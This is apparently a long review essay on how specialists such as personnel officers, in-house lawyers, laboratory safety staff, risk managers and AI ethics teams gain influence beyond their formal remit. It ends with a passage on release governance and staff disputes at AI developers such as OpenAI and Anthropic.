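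Specialists can exaggerate a threat without writing anything false. James Dertouzos and colleagues at the RAND Corporation studied 120 Californian wrongful-termination cases that reached a jury between 1980 and 1986. Employees won about two-thirds of them, and the average award was about $650,000, which would alarm most employers. But a few huge awards raised the average, and the median was about $177,000. Very few firings lead to a jury trial. If a company fires 1,000 people and one of them wins the median award, the cost is $177 per firing, plus legal fees.

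Published cases leave out private settlements, so they probably understate the risk somewhat. The size of the worst award also matters, because a small firm could reasonably fear one ruinous award even when the average cost was low. In *The Evolution of Unjust-Dismissal Legislation in the United States* (1989), the economist Alan Krueger argued that large and unpredictable awards eventually lead employer groups to support unjust-dismissal laws, because such laws define everyone's rights and limit what employers have to pay. But those groups may have got their idea of the danger from the same journals.

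An exaggerated threat gives more work and influence to the people who interpret it. Suppose a factory manager has always fired people on his own. The company's president reads about a large award to a fired employee and asks the personnel director what to do. She recommends written warnings, a review of every dismissal by her office, and a new employee handbook that promises nobody a permanent job. The factory manager now has to persuade her before he can fire anyone. A second opinion from an employment lawyer may not help the president much, since the lawyer reads similar articles and also earns money by helping companies prevent lawsuits.

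The personnel director's remit includes warning the president about lawsuits but not deciding which workers the factory keeps, although that becomes part of her job once the president makes her review a formal sign-off. Edelman and her co-authors documented only the first step, the exaggeration. They had good evidence of what specialists wrote, but not of how many executives believed it or changed their practices as a result.

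### From company procedures to legal standards

Edelman's later work on discrimination law examined the influence of personnel specialists and lawyers on the courts. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment without specifying what procedures an employer needed. In Edelman's account, specialists decided which procedures were needed, and judges eventually accepted their answer.

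1. Specialists recommend a procedure, such as an internal office for complaints.
2. Employers copy it from one another until most large companies have one.
3. When an employee sues, the company's lawyers present the procedure as evidence of fair treatment.
4. Judges come to treat the procedure as relevant, and later as a sign of compliance, without examining whether it works.

Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the law's content comes partly from the organisations it regulates. In 2011 she and four colleagues published an analysis of 1,024 federal opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999, and found that judges had increasingly deferred to company procedures in this way. The Supreme Court gave such procedures formal weight in two 1998 harassment cases, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. Employers can now defend themselves against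 some harassment claims by showing that they took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the complaint procedure or other safeguards.

In *Inventing Equal Opportunity* (2009), the sociologist Frank Dobbin argued that personnel specialists did more than legislators or judges to define equal opportunity in practice. They adapted devices they already knew, such as formal job descriptions and the grievance procedures that many companies had negotiated with unions. Dobbin also described how, after the Reagan administration reduced enforcement in the 1980s, personnel specialists began to promote many equal opportunity programmes as diversity management, which they said was good for business. Fear of lawsuits therefore can't fully explain why companies kept the programmes, which by then had their own staff and a commercial justification.

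No company assigned its personnel office to influence how federal judges understood discrimination, so this would be influence well beyond the office's remit. It resembles the spread of the hypothetical monopolist test, but it has no obvious single author, and the evidence that specialists caused the change is weaker. Judges may have found complaint procedures reasonable for their own reasons, or wanted a quick way to dispose of a growing number of cases. Either would also have produced more deference over time.

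### In-house lawyers who play down legal risk

Many company lawyers play down legal danger, which is not what we would expect if interpreting threats were a reliable source of power. For *Cops, Counsel, and Entrepreneurs*, Nelson and Nielsen (2000) interviewed 42 in-house lawyers at 22 large American corporations and sorted them into three roles.

| Role | Rule for classifying the lawyer | Share |
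|---|---|---|
| Cop | Gives only legal advice, can refuse or go over a manager's head, and doesn't promote legal work to managers | 17% |
| Counsel | Fits neither of the other two descriptions | 50% |
| Entrepreneur | Gives business advice and promotes legal work in business terms | 33% |

The share of lawyers classed as counsel is large partly because counsel was the default category. The same lawyer could also act differently in different situations, so the percentages describe tendencies rather than fixed types.

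The cops' influence was mostly within their remit. One, a vice president at a chemical company, told executives that they would have no defence in court if they carried out an illegal plan. The entrepreneurs did more than executives had traditionally asked of lawyers. One had taken subsidiaries public and took part in strategic planning, but his remit had grown because his chairman and chief financial officer consulted him on strategy and had never expected purely legal advice.

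A bank's general counsel, whom Nelson and Nielsen classified as a "counsel", is a clearer example of influence beyond a remit. He spent only about a tenth of his time practising law. Officially he set out the risks and let managers choose, but he saw it as his job to make sure they chose what he thought was right. He said he sometimes led them to his view while letting them think it was their own. Hardly anyone else in the sample admitted to deceiving managers about legal issues. He may also have exaggerated his success, since an executive he believed he had steered might describe the conversation differently.

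Ten of the 11 lawyers in top management said that they made the final decision about whether the company should take a legal risk, compared with 35 per cent of the other lawyers (about 11 of 31). The remaining half of the sample said that businesspeople usually decided. The senior lawyers' answers are weak evidence of lateral influence, because a seat on a management committee may come with the formal right to decide.

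Eighteen of the 42 lawyers said they promoted their services inside the company, and 13 of those said this affected their legal advice. They wanted managers to keep consulting them. One lawyer explained that managers who saw his department as police would go elsewhere or proceed without lawyers. Others complained that managers shopped around for the most lenient lawyer.

Nelson and Nielsen saw this at a financial corporation they called Alphacorp, where they interviewed 34 people. One manager used a "hard-line" lawyer for a hostile negotiation and a gentler one to renew a friendly contract. Another manager wanted to create a subsidiary that could be more commercially aggressive than its parent company. Earlier legal advice had suggested that this wasn't possible, but a lawyer known for creative solutions found a way. That lawyer had a large effect while doing his assigned job, since finding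 legal ways to do what a manager wants is ordinary legal work.

Another Alphacorp lawyer seems to have helped reverse a subsidiary president's decision on an ethical question outside the lawyer's remit. A midlevel executive believed that the company should, for ethical reasons, tell a third party that it was negotiating with someone else, but the president refused. The executive then went to the lawyer, who raised the issue in a memo that was not a legal opinion, and the company eventually disclosed the negotiations. The account comes only from the executive who wanted the disclosure, and the president may have changed his mind for another reason.

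These interviews seem to conflict with the study of professional journals, but the two groups of specialists had different incentives. Someone writing for a journal doesn't have to get along with a factory manager, while an in-house lawyer needs managers to bring her their problems. A legal threat may get her invited to a meeting, but if she warns people constantly, they may stop inviting her. An Alphacorp accountant noticed that executives tended to back off when a lawyer told them of a legal problem but argued with accountants over accounting rules. Because their warnings still had unusual influence, lawyers had some reason to use them sparingly.

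Nelson and Nielsen thought that entrepreneurial lawyers had become more common since studies in the 1960s and 1970s. They acknowledged that they had no direct data on change over time. Their sample was also elite, with 70 per cent of the lawyers either belonging to top management or running a law department.

### Two safety groups in the same laboratories

Most field studies compare specialists who work with different people, so differences between those people might explain the result. Huising (2015), in *To Hive or to Hold?*, avoided this problem by following two groups of safety staff who oversaw the same 71 laboratories at a large American university. Health physicists were responsible for radioactive materials and biosafety officers for biological ones. Both groups could set rules, train researchers and inspect their work. They had similar qualifications, and neither had caused recorded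 problems.

The biosafety officers concentrated on expert tasks such as reviewing research plans, and left waste collection and emergency clean-ups to contractors, other university staff and the laboratories themselves. The health physicists did everything themselves, including collecting waste and wiping floors and sinks to test for contamination. Huising called these menial tasks scut work, a term from medicine. The tasks brought the health physicists into each laboratory two or three times a month, while the biosafety officers usually came once a year.

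After an inspection by the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1999, the university agreed to create a system for managing compliance. It planned to move routine responsibility for safety from the specialists to the academic departments. This required the specialists to write down what they knew, but neither group of specialists did. The new system also had coordinators who heard researchers' complaints and passed them to managers.

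Researchers raised 13 complaints about the biosafety officers, 11 of which reached managers. They raised seven about the health physicists, who settled all seven in the laboratory. Managers used the complaints to learn how the biosafety officers worked, then made the officers write standard procedures and transferred oversight of much of their work to the departments. Managers also gave responsibility for biologically contaminated needles and broken glass to the health physicists, who asked for more staff and money in return.

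For example, health physicists and biosafety officers both required researchers to keep certain laboratory doors closed, which researchers hated because they often had their hands full. When a health physicist found an open door, he listened to the complaints, agreed that the rule was a nuisance, and asked the researcher to close the door anyway. He looked in and waved over the next two days. The biosafety officers reprimanded people at annual inspections and didn't know how unpopular their version of the rule was. When coordinators asked which law required it, the officers admitted that it was their own professional judgement, and managers abolished it.

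The health physicists' door rule survived, though no one had shown that it was better. Researchers had asked them why doors needed to be closed if the radioactive material was already in a locked refrigerator. The question might have embarrassed the health physicists too, but because of their good relations, it never reached a manager either.

The health physicists also did favours that had nothing to do with radiation. They lent a professor their laboratory while builders worked on his, and he later told them useful things about the faculty. When a department planned to move several laboratories, its members spent 70 minutes learning that they would need expensive contractors for the chemical and biological materials. A health physicist then took only a few minutes to promise that his group would move the radioactive materials itself if researchers stopped work two days before the move.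 A faculty member thanked him for sticking up for them.

The health physicists used most of this influence to do what the university had assigned them to do, which was to get researchers to follow radiation rules. They went beyond their remit when they helped defeat the university's plan to transfer their responsibilities to the departments, a decision that belonged to the administration. They kept control of their work by refusing to write down their methods and by giving managers no complaints to use against them. Crozier's maintenance workers had a similar advantage, since nobody else could reduce their work to rules.

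Huising spent about four months with the two groups, five days a week, and then returned regularly for 22 months, so she could trace individual complaints from the laboratory bench to a manager's decision. This makes her explanation more convincing than a simple comparison of 13 complaints with seven. However, her evidence is about authority, not safety. A laboratory that likes its safety officer might complain less and still be careless, and the health physicists corrected mistakes privately, which left no record for managers to check. *Co-opting regulation*, based on 17 months in a bioscience laboratory, found that scientists used their own judgement to fit safety rules to their expert practices, which helps explain why people comply with some rules more than others. Some of the compliance that Huising observed may therefore have depended on which rules suited the research.

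Huising also expected her findings to apply only under certain conditions. In her study, the researchers had higher status than the safety staff and could cause trouble for them. Their complaints mattered because managers had begun to collect them and wanted to change how the specialists worked. Before 1999, the biosafety officers had worked in the same detached way for about twenty years without losing anything by it.

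### When menial work backfires

Some quality managers in Italian hospitals also did menial work for people of higher status, which made their own position worse. In a Journal of Management Studies post about their study of 12 hospitals, Giovanni Radaelli, Graeme Currie and Saku Mantere describe managers who helped senior doctors design care across several departments. Some tried to impress the doctors by promising grand gestures and by organising and transcribing meetings, which doctors usually left to secretaries or junior staff. This got them into important clinical meetings, but the doctors often treated them as subordinates there.

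Some doctors were also eager to learn the quality managers' methods for finding waste in a process and then exclude the managers from the design. The doctors didn't want people without clinical training to decide what counted as waste. These managers lacked influence even within their remit, because other people applied the methods they supplied.

The difference between the two kinds of menial work probably explains much of the contrast with the laboratories. A health physicist who tests a sink for contamination learns something he needs for his expert work, and he still has the authority to tell researchers what to do about it. A quality manager who types up minutes learns what the doctors said, but the task gives her little say over what they do next, and anyone else in the room could have done it.

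Other quality managers did better by combining their own methods with what they learned about strategy and clinical practice. One group kept this mixture opaque and gained autonomy and authority. A second group shared it openly and presented themselves as able to help departments work together. Executives and doctors wanted this knowledge but could not reproduce it, and they asked the second group to do the same in other areas, such as clinical safety, which extended the managers' influence beyond their original assignment. This weakens the idea that experts have to be secretive to keep their position, since people may still need an expert who explains everything if the knowledge is easier to understand than to reproduce.

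The post is a summary with practical advice for managers, so it leaves out some evidence, including how many of the 12 hospitals fell into each group. The successful strategies might have been easier to adopt in hospitals where doctors already respected quality managers, so that respect may not have resulted from the strategies.

### Safety managers in a construction company

Safety managers at a construction company face the same problem as the health physicists, but on a larger scale, because the sites are scattered and the people running them want to finish on time. The safety managers Daudigeos studied at one multinational used unobtrusive tactics to get around their limited power to give orders, but they also had to get colleagues to see their involvement as legitimate.

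An earlier paper, *Bringing institutional change inside the organization* (Daudigeos and Pitesa, 2011), identified three activities among safety professionals selected from a sample of 231 subsidiaries of a large construction company. The professionals sought institutional support, such as a policy signed by a senior executive. They "manufactured" consent among the people who would have to change their habits. They also recruited allies to share the work, since one safety manager can't be everywhere at once. Daudigeos and Pitesa proposed that "structural nomadism" made these activities easier. The term suggests that professionals gain from moving around the organisation instead of settling in one part of it.

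Most of this influence helped these people carry out their remit. The company employed them to improve safety, and the tactics made up for their lack of power to order it. A safety manager would go beyond that remit by, for example, using a friendship with a site director to change which subcontractor won a bid on price. Unobtrusive tactics make such cases hard to detect, because the director may remember the safety manager's suggestion as his own idea. The two papers share an author and an industry and may describe the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies.

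### Risk managers at two banks

In *How experts gain influence*, Anette Mikes, Matthew Hall and Yuval Millo compared risk managers at two British banks, which they called Saxon and Anglo, over five years. They report that the two groups had the same influence in theory, but that in practice Saxon's group did critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own areas of expertise.

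They attributed the difference to four skills. "Trailblazing" means finding new uses for one's expertise, such as applying it to a problem nobody has yet recognised. "Toolmaking" means building one's expertise into tools that spread it to other people. The other two were teamwork and translation. Saxon's risk managers were strong in all four skills, and Anglo's in only some.

Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015), in *How do risk managers become influential?*, concentrated on toolmaking, which they defined broadly to include both the personal connections that risk managers built with decision-makers and how they adopted, used and changed their tools. An invented example shows how the two are connected. A risk manager designs a one-page form on which lending managers list what could go wrong with a large loan. If she just emails it to them, they may fill it in carelessly after they have approved the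 loan. If she first sits with several of them and removes the questions they find useless, they may start filling it in before they decide, so that her questions affect decisions on loans she never sees.

Saxon's group is the strongest candidate here for influence beyond a remit, because its work extended throughout the bank. How much of that influence went beyond its remit depends on what Saxon had asked the group to do. If the bank had assigned it to advise every department, then doing so was within its remit.

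The explanation is also partly circular. If researchers recognise good toolmaking by whether other managers use the tools, then toolmaking is already a form of influence and can't fully explain it. A stronger test would rate the tools before anyone knew whether managers would adopt them. Influence may also have had other causes, such as a chief executive at Saxon who cared more about risk.

Experts can also gain influence without relying on tools. In *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, Mikes found that risk staff at some banks were devoted to measurement, while those at others were sceptical of it and gave top managers scenarios and expert opinions about emerging dangers. She also found that risk experts sometimes tried to limit their responsibilities rather than expand them. Accepting a role in more decisions may expose them to blame when those decisions lead to losses.

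### Which mechanisms recur

The mechanisms that appear in several of these studies did not work for everyone who tried them, and the failures help show what each one requires.

| Mechanism | Where it seems to have worked | Where it failed or had limits |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting outside threats | Personnel specialists and lawyers who warned of lawsuits | In-house lawyers whom managers avoided for refusing too often |
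| Ties across units | Health physicists, and the quality managers who shared their knowledge | Biosafety officers, who knew professors but few of the people at the bench |
| Tools and standards | Saxon's risk managers, and Dobbin's personnel specialists | Biosafety officers, whose written procedures let others take over their work |
| Being hard to replace | Quality managers who combined methods with local knowledge | Quality managers who taught doctors their methods or took minutes |

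The evidence is broadest for ties across units, which recur in laboratories, hospitals, construction and banking. Contact with the people who carry out the work or make the decision seems to matter more than contact with the most prestigious people. One biosafety officer crossed a street to greet a famous professor, but researchers still took their complaints to managers.

A tool spreads a specialist's way of thinking, but it may also let other people manage without the specialist. Saxon's risk managers kept adapting their tools. But after the biosafety officers wrote their procedures under pressure, laboratory managers could largely bypass the officers when setting up a laboratory. The FTC's economists similarly lost influence while their test for defining markets stayed in use.

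Expertise alone explains little of the difference in influence in the best-matched comparisons. The two laboratory groups had similar qualifications, and the two banks' risk managers had the same formal standing. Expertise may still be important, since nearly everyone in these studies had enough of it to get the job.

The main weakness of all these comparisons is the small number of groups. Huising observed 71 laboratories, but only two groups of safety staff. Suppose a researcher considers ten traits unrelated to influence, and each group has each trait with a probability of one half. Each trait then has a one in four chance of being present in the influential group and absent from the other, so on average 2.5 of the ten will seem to explain the difference. With eight groups, four of them influential, the chance that a trait fits perfectly falls to one in 256, and the average number of false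 explanations falls to about 0.04. Watching each step, as Huising did with the complaints, rules out some false explanations but not all.

As with Crozier's factories, a few sites can't show how common any of this is. Companies with something to hide about their specialists may refuse researchers access, and companies where specialists and managers agree on everything make less interesting case studies. The samples also contain people who still had their jobs when the researcher arrived, so they probably leave out some specialists who tried to extend their influence and failed badly.

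A large university could test the laboratory findings with a modest experiment. Its biosafety officers could collect the waste themselves in a randomly chosen half of its laboratories, while contractors continued to collect it in the rest. The rules and the officers would be the same in both halves. The university would need to count both complaints and the hazards found in unannounced inspections, since researchers may stop complaining about a safety officer they like without becoming more careful.

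## Interviews and surveys of ethics and safety staff in technology companies

Many technology companies employ people to find and reduce the harm their AI products might do, as when a recommendation system serves some groups of users badly or a chatbot insults them. Companies usually call this work AI ethics or responsible AI. Like the health physicists in the university laboratories, these specialists depend on good relations with people who have other priorities, but they often have no rules to enforce. The main interviews with them took place in 2023 or earlier, before the companies that develop the most advanced models had their current safety teams, so the interviews are best read as history.

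### Finding problems and fixing them

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports interviews with 26 people in the United States who had worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Half worked for social media companies and half for companies that mainly serve other businesses. Most were engineers, researchers or project managers who measured harms, built tools and advised product teams.

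Ethics and safety staff had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem rarely interferes with a product team's other goals, while fixing it may delay a launch or remove a feature. One ethics team got a fairness metric into its company's system for A/B tests, which compare how users respond to two versions of a product. Engineers could then see whether an update treated some users worse. But a member of the team said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

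The product teams made the final decision. In one dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to block some sensitive inputs and outputs that people might misuse. The product team saw the feature as a selling point and kept it, but followed the ethics team's more cautious advice on other parts of the system. The scientist who described this also recalled that, before a major launch, the ethics team was told it had three months and "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". That company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. But the same person supplied several of the study's other vivid examples, so these may describe one unusually difficult employer.

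When ethics and safety staff lost such disputes, the product teams had not necessarily neglected competent advice. Participants often admitted that they knew little about how product teams made decisions, so they could not tell whether the teams had ignored a warning or considered and rejected it. Several also thought that their proper role was to provide information. Even the scientist who had three months to prepare for the launch believed that product managers should make the final choice, since a model also has to be useful and affordable.

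Ethics staff also narrowed their requests before making them. One engineer found that product teams usually thought about ethics at the very end of development, so the engineer concentrated on fixes that were still possible then instead of recommending new data. Unlike in the transport department, the specialists themselves dropped proposals because they expected a refusal. A high rate of accepted recommendations would therefore exaggerate their influence.

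Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that a better measure is how often a product team approves an update after a bias metric has crossed a warning threshold. Suppose 30 updates cross it and the company releases 24 of them anyway. To test whether the warning mattered, the company could hide the metric from a randomly chosen half of its teams while still recording it. If those teams released 27 of 30 such updates, the warning raised the chance of stopping one from 10 to 20 per cent, which is an influence of 0.1 on Dahl's measure. The company would also need to count how many updates crossed the threshold in each half, because engineers who can see the metric may correct a problem early.

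### Vetoes and personal risk

In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI. The interviewees most commonly described a lack of accountability, poorly informed trade-offs and misaligned incentives, in companies that acted only under outside pressure. The researchers presented early findings at a workshop during a machine learning conference. The workshop's recommendations included giving people at several levels of an organisation the power to veto, which could let ethics staff stop a product.

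If ethics staff had a veto, approval would become part of their job, so using the veto to prevent harm would no longer count as influence beyond their remit. The recommendation of a veto is good evidence of what these practitioners felt they lacked, but it does not show that a veto would work. Product teams might tell ethics staff less if those staff could cancel a launch, much as some managers avoided strict in-house lawyers.

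Staff who want to stop a product but have no veto must persuade colleagues, and may annoy them. Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, called these staff "ethics entrepreneurs" and described how the risk falls on them as individuals. An employee who objects to a popular product puts their own career at risk, even when invoking principles the company may itself have published. Ali and colleagues found this risk especially high for people from marginalised backgrounds. It could also help explain why ethics staff prefer measuring problems to fixing them, since measurement doesn't require anyone to give up a feature.

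### Why ethics staff lose arguments and how they win some

Ethics staff mostly blamed their weak influence on owning no products, warning about harms that were hard to quantify, and depending on a few executives for their budgets. Their successes help show how much each of these factors matters.

Lack of ownership can't be the whole explanation, because ethics staff could change products they didn't own when the law supported them. According to one participant, one lawyer's statement that regulation required a change would override any amount of disagreement from executives. Some companies set up well-funded teams to document models or make advert delivery fairer because of existing or expected laws. Like the personnel specialists who warned employers about lawsuits, ethics staff in these cases used legal risk to gain influence, though they often needed a lawyer to make the threat believable.

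It is unclear whether vague or specific laws help ethics and safety staff more. Rakova and colleagues discuss research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan on corporate privacy staff, who gained autonomy and power when ambiguity outside the company made it rely on their judgement, as Crozier's theory would predict. Ahlawat and colleagues instead want more specific standards with real penalties, because their participants were best able to get action when requirements were definite. Both could be right, since a vague law may give experts more freedom to choose the remedy, while a specific one makes it harder for anyone to refuse to act. However, a law that is specific enough might also let a company replace its ethics staff with a checklist.

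The difficulty of quantifying harm seems to matter a great deal. Product managers thought in terms of targets for the next few months, and one engineer said that ethics arguments could not compete with a promise to contribute 20 per cent of a team's main goal by the end of the quarter. During elections, public unrest or a scandal, however, product teams gave ethics staff much more freedom to change a model. The ethics staff still didn't own the product, but the harm had become concrete. One engineer's method for separating types of sensitive content during such periods later grew into a broader project. A crisis also attracts executives' attention, so better evidence of harm may not be the only reason ethics staff gained this freedom. Participants at several companies said some problems that made the news after a release had been known beforehand, which suggests that more information would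 not always have been enough.

Budgets affected how much ethics staff could attempt. Particular executives funded expensive work, such as building new datasets, and their support also helped staff negotiate with product teams. Several participants lost their jobs in layoffs, either before the study or after their interviews. But a team's lack of influence may also lead to budget cuts, since executives can easily cut a team that has changed few products. The interviews took place in a year of heavy layoffs, when anyone would have worried about budgets.

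Ethics staff also presented fixes as improvements to the product. This worked best when the product team would benefit anyway, so some of these fixes might have happened without the ethics staff. A manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get approval for work that carried no near-term legal risk and would seriously harm the product's results. Another participant wanted to promote local civic content on a social media platform, but the product team resisted because such content was too small a part of the platform to affect its main goals.

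Ethics teams made their clearest lasting gains through procedures. Some began with voluntary reviews before a release and had to ask product teams to take part. Over time, product teams got used to the reviews and senior leaders made them compulsory. The ethics staff had helped create a formal step in the release process that was outside their original remit, though they still could not always decide what happened after a review.

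### Product managers as guardrails

Ethics staff tend to see product managers, who set a product team's priorities and coordinate its engineers and designers, as the decision-makers. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, most of them in technology, and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries. Google funded the study, and a large Californian technology company helped recruit interviewees, who were assured that the company would not see their answers.

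Almost all the actions interviewees described were small, such as keeping private data out of an outside company's model or checking that the web addresses in a chatbot's answer were real. Their usual examples did not include delaying a product. One interviewee pointed out that promotions depended heavily on releasing products. Smith and colleagues concluded that product managers act more as "guardrails", upholding standards set by senior leaders, than as "gatekeepers" with independent authority over ethical decisions.

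The product managers' account conflicts with what the ethics staff reported, and both groups had reason to say that someone else made the decision. A product manager who says that leaders set the standards bears less responsibility if the product does harm. But both accounts could be sincere. One product manager trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible, because so many teams had to agree before anything reached users. If the ethics team meanwhile assumes that the product manager will weigh its warning, the company can release a product without anyone having decided that its risks are acceptable. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to interview product managers and ethics staff about the same launches.

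The survey tested whether conditions in a company went with particular practices. Respondents reported whether their leaders had expressed commitment to responsible AI and which of eight practices they or their teams used. These included relatively cheap ones, such as reviews by a team, and more demanding ones, such as audits and tests for bias. In simplified form, the logistic regression for each practice is

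log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bL

where p is the probability that a respondent reports the practice, and L is 1 if the respondent reports leadership commitment and 0 if not. The number eᵇ is the odds ratio, or how many times higher the odds of the practice are with commitment than without it. It ranged from 1.94 to 4.42 and was statistically significant for all eight practices. An earlier draft gave 2.38 for testing for bias and 3.72 for working with responsible AI colleagues.

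An odds ratio of 4.42 can mean that a practice is only about 2.6 times as common. If 20 per cent of people without committed leaders use it, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.42 gives odds of about 1.1, or a probability of 52 per cent. With the lowest ratio, 1.94, the figure rises only to 33 per cent. Smith and colleagues write that leadership commitment and organisational principles made some practices "up to fourteen times more likely". This is probably an odds ratio too, because a practice that a fifth of people already use can't become more than five times as common.

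The word "made" is also too strong, because the survey measured everything at one time and didn't assign leaders to companies at random. Several other explanations would produce the same association:

- A bank's regulator might push its executives to talk about responsible AI and its product teams to audit their models. The executives' words would then go with audits without causing them.
- A team that has already started testing for bias might persuade its leaders to support the work publicly.
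- Employees who care about the subject may notice what their leaders say and remember more of their own good practices. One interviewee had to search Google during the interview to find his company's principles. In a survey, someone like him might report no commitment even if his leaders had expressed it often.

Many respondents may also have wanted to make themselves and their employers look good. Having several employees in each company answer separately would help. Surveying the same teams before and after a change of chief executive, and checking their answers against audit records, would help more.

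In the earlier draft, respondents who worried more about being called troublemakers were also much less comfortable raising concerns (a correlation of 0.61), which is unsurprising because the two questions are so similar. They also had slightly more suggestions for their supervisors (0.12), so companies may be missing some useful advice, but this correlation accounts for only about 1.4 per cent of the variation.

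### Recent evidence and missing people

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 empirical papers, found that responsible AI work has become more professional and routine, but that practitioners often still lack expertise, training and organisational support. This suggests that the older complaints have outlasted the first ethics teams. However, the review covers about five years of research, so some of its evidence dates from the same period as the 2023 interviews.

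Studies of ordinary technology companies may also be a poor guide to frontier AI developers, where safety staff may test the company's most important product instead of advising dozens of separate product teams. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) drew on interviews from August and September 2025 that included current and former research scientists at frontier companies. The interviewers asked about deployment decisions but focused on whether AI could automate AI research, so the study was not designed to measure the influence of safety staff.

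Signed accounts by former employees address the question more directly, but each is one person's testimony. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control future AI systems, wrote when he left in May 2024 that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI the following year, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that many people there worked on safety, and that they focused more on practical risks such as abuse and self-harm than on theoretical ones such as an AI seeking power. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can employ many people to make its current products safer while giving less to research on future systems, but neither shows how often safety staff changed a decision.

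People bound by confidentiality agreements are probably the most important group missing from this research. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. The employees who know most about a disputed release are likely to be the least free to describe it, because they have the most confidential information. Anonymity helps only partly, because a detailed account of a release may identify one of the few people who worked on it.

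Ahlawat and colleagues also left out legal and policy teams, although their participants considered lawyers the most able to overrule an executive. Executives are largely missing too, and some may remember being persuaded by a warning that the ethics staff thought they had ignored.

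## Release decisions, pauses and dismissals at AI developers

Since 2023, leaked emails, open letters and company announcements have revealed several disputes inside AI developers, most of them at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Safety staff pressed executives over what to release and how fast to move, and some lost their jobs. Whether anyone exceeded their remit depends first on who had the right to decide.

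### Who can approve a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a five-step release procedure for dangerous models. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and the ability to speed up AI research.

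1. Staff test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it, and write up the results.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold called High or a more dangerous one called Critical. It can ask for more tests first.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reviews the planned safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or propose stronger ones.
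4. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The Safety Advisory Group is therefore mostly a staff unit, although its members hold senior jobs. It decides a few things itself, including whether an unclear case falls under the framework. It can also delay a release by asking for more evidence, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. OpenAI expects the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible, which limits this power somewhat.

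Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that in April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson said the group's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, was "functionally heading up all of the governance work". This included judging which safeguards were necessary. On paper she could only recommend safeguards, so the remark suggests that she had real authority, though over a question OpenAI had assigned to her. The chair serves for one year, which makes each chair easier to replace and, on Hickson's theory, less powerful.

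The board committee has also changed since OpenAI created it in May 2024. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was a member at first, so he helped to oversee his own decisions. He had left by September, when the computer scientist Zico Kolter became chair. OpenAI said then that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company complies with Californian and European laws on advanced AI. The Safety Advisory Group and several executives can propose changes to the document, but the legal department determines which changes are required. Lawyers could use this position to influence which tests the evaluators run, much as personnel specialists influenced what counted as fair treatment of employees. That would exceed their remit, but so far it is only a possibility.

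Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave one person more power over releases. Under its responsible scaling policy as it stood in 2025, staff tested a model and collected comments from reviewers, and then the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision. Before going ahead, they had to share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. Because a release needed the officer's approval, blocking an unsafe one was within the officer's remit. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, was also a founder of the company and its chief science officer, so the person checking releases also helped to run the company's research.

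In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that governance bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council would approve its plans for dangerous models. The wording doesn't specify which body decides in a particular case, so an outsider would find it harder to tell whether someone there had influenced a decision beyond their remit.

### The 2023 staff letter

The best-known case of employees reversing a decision at an AI developer is Altman's return to OpenAI, which had little to do with safety testing. The board removed him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and two days later appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, about 95 per cent of the staff then signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring Altman back. They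 threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and the board soon agreed to his return.

None of the employees who signed the letter was responsible for choosing the chief executive, so its effect was outside their remit. The evidence that it mattered is fairly good, since the board took a public position on a known date and abandoned it within days. But Microsoft and other investors were also pressing for Altman's return, and Microsoft's offer of jobs made the employees' threat to resign believable. Many employees also had a financial interest in his return, because his removal endangered a planned sale of their shares.

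The letter's force as a protest depended on how many employees signed it. Losing one researcher would have been an inconvenience, but the board could not have run OpenAI with only one employee in twenty left.

Several of the people most concerned about safety, including Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, appear not to have signed the letter, although Leike called on the board to resign. The case is therefore good evidence of the power of a collective threat to leave, but not of the influence of safety specialists. If anything, the letter strengthened an executive whose priorities Leike later said he had disagreed with for some time.

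### The Superalignment team's computing power

Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Leike's complaint about computing power when he left was therefore partly about this promise. Obsolete cites a Fortune report that the team never received the promised amount.

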